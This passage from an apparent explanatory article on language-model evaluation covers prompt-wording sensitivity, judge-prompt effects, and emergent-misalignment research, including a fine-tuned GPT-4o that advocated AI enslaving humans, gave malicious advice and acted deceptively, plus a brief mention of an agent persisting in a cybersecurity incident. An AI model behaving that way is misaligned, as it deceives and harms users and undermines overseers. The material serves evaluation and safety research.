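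The experiments were simple in other ways too. Most models were small, most answers were a single "yes" or "no", and all the demonstrations pointed the same way, whereas a real conversation contains mixed evidence about many things at once. The 70-billion-weight model also switched after only a few demonstrations, much sooner than the small models, so an evaluator can't use a small model's crossover to predict a large one's.

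### Small changes in wording

The belief-change law counts demonstrations and ignores how anyone phrases them. Phrasing can matter a good deal. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in common benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how far scores fell, in percent, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

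| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's performance, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5's. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier and so easier. In 63 percent of cases, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking, so a small lead on a benchmark may depend on the wording its designers happened to choose.

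Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers ten questions in ten wordings each and gets 50 of the 100 answers right. If it gets the same five questions right in every wording, wording accounts for none of the variation. If it gets each question right in five wordings and wrong in the other five, wording accounts for all of it. For some of the models they tested, wording accounted for up to half the variation. This is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from random choices during sampling.

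Larger models seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, though they are still affected. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that size, fine-tuning and demonstrations in the prompt all reduced sensitivity. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily help. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in its thinking mode by about 15 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, although the samples contained only 100 questions.

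Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid marking. A program that looks for a fixed form of answer will mark a correct reply wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently. With this kind of marking, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

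That is convincing for average scores, but individual answers were less stable. People checked a sample of the answers and gave 73 percent of the questions the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27 percent, whether the model was right depended on the template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), explains the difference. A wording usually helps with some questions and hurts with others, and this accounted for 54 percent of the variability on average. These effects largely cancel out in an average, but a safety researcher may care about a single harmful answer.

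When a language model is the judge, its own prompt can also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the instructions given to the same judge. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's moved by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording. Hua and colleagues' judge could check against the right answer, whereas judging harm leaves much more room for interpretation.

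Running one prompt many times is no substitute for rewording it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from a table of data. Some chose nearly the same genes every time they received one prompt, and a very different set when they received another with slightly different wording. (The prompts also differed a little in emphasis, so the change was not purely a matter of style.)

Some findings about chatbots' behaviour hold when the prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would protect first, for example a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The findings held when another model rewrote 262 of the prompts, although other rewordings might change them.

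### Behaviour nobody expected

All these methods require someone to have thought of the behaviour. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a behaviour that almost nobody had thought of. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user that it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, gave the effect its name. The fine-tuning had changed the model's weights, but later work found a similar effect from examples in a prompt.

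When the researchers added a harmless reason for the insecure code to the training data, such as a lesson on computer security, the broad misalignment did not appear. The model evidently learned from the circumstances in which the code appeared as well as from the code itself. Someone inspecting only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Before publication, the team asked people to predict the result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a pre-registered survey, presumably the same one, in which experts failed to predict the result. Pre-registration means the researchers recorded their plan in advance, so they could not change the questions or analysis afterwards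 to make the finding look more surprising.

Soligo and colleagues suggest that a model becomes broadly harmful because this is easier to learn than giving bad answers on one subject only. They could train a model to limit its bad answers to one subject, but only by adding a penalty during training. Without the penalty, training tended to produce general misalignment, which fitted the training examples better and was less easily disturbed by small changes.

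Others argue that the effect is less mysterious than it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would bring out the misalignment, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning:

1. They ran the harmful training prompts through the original model, recorded the residual stream in a middle layer, and averaged the vectors.
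2. They did the same for each of 822 test prompts and measured how far each vector was from that average.
3. They fine-tuned the model, gave it the test prompts, and had GPT-5.4 score each reply from 0 to 100 for how harmful or malicious it was.

Replies got worse the closer a test prompt was to the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

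The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The harm therefore spreads further to prompts that resemble the training data.

This is progress, but the prediction was easier than the one the experts faced. Li and colleagues already knew that these datasets cause misalignment and predicted where it would be worst. They also averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts, which hides differences between individual prompts, and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. Nobody has shown that the method would have identified insecure code as a risk before the first experiment.

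Their further tests show how unstable the scores for a single prompt can be. They took eight questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, in 200 different ways. The average score for the same question typically varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, and distance from the training data did not reliably predict these changes. A measure they had fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

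Even the size of the effect is hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

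### What to vary in a test

An evaluator can't test every situation but can vary the parts of the context that are known to matter, such as its length, its wording and the order of its examples. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists example order among the things on which a model's output depends. Because of the attention mask, swapping two examples changes what the network computes at both positions. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random selections of examples, which would hide any effect of order, so an evaluator should look at how much the results vary between orders as well as at the average.

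Predictions also need to account for the model's own earlier turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. A model with a constant 99 percent chance of getting each step right would complete 69 steps without an error in half of its runs. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps.

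To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then checked its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, as if the old mistakes were demonstrations of how to answer. Some very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

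Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned in training to produce the right result instead of continuing the pattern, or the software's removal of their earlier reasoning may have helped. But sums are a narrow test. In the replays of its cybersecurity incident, Claude Mythos 5 also reasoned in writing but still tended to continue what it had been doing.

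Evaluators should run the same test after a correct history, after a faulty one, and after one the model produced itself. With agents, they also have to consider the state of the outside world. If an agent has damaged a file, deleting the mistake from the transcript does not repair the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing errors from the history this way can do harm.

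These things need to be varied together, because varying them one at a time from a short, tidy prompt can miss large effects. Suppose a rewording adds 2 to the log-odds of the invented behaviour, as the steering vector did. With no demonstrations, it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points, and an evaluator would probably dismiss it. With 36 demonstrations, the same rewording raises it by 38 points. Four lengths, three orders, five wordings and two kinds of history make 120 combinations. If that is too many to test thoroughly, the evaluator can pick a combination at random for each run, which will at least include some long prompts with unusual wording.
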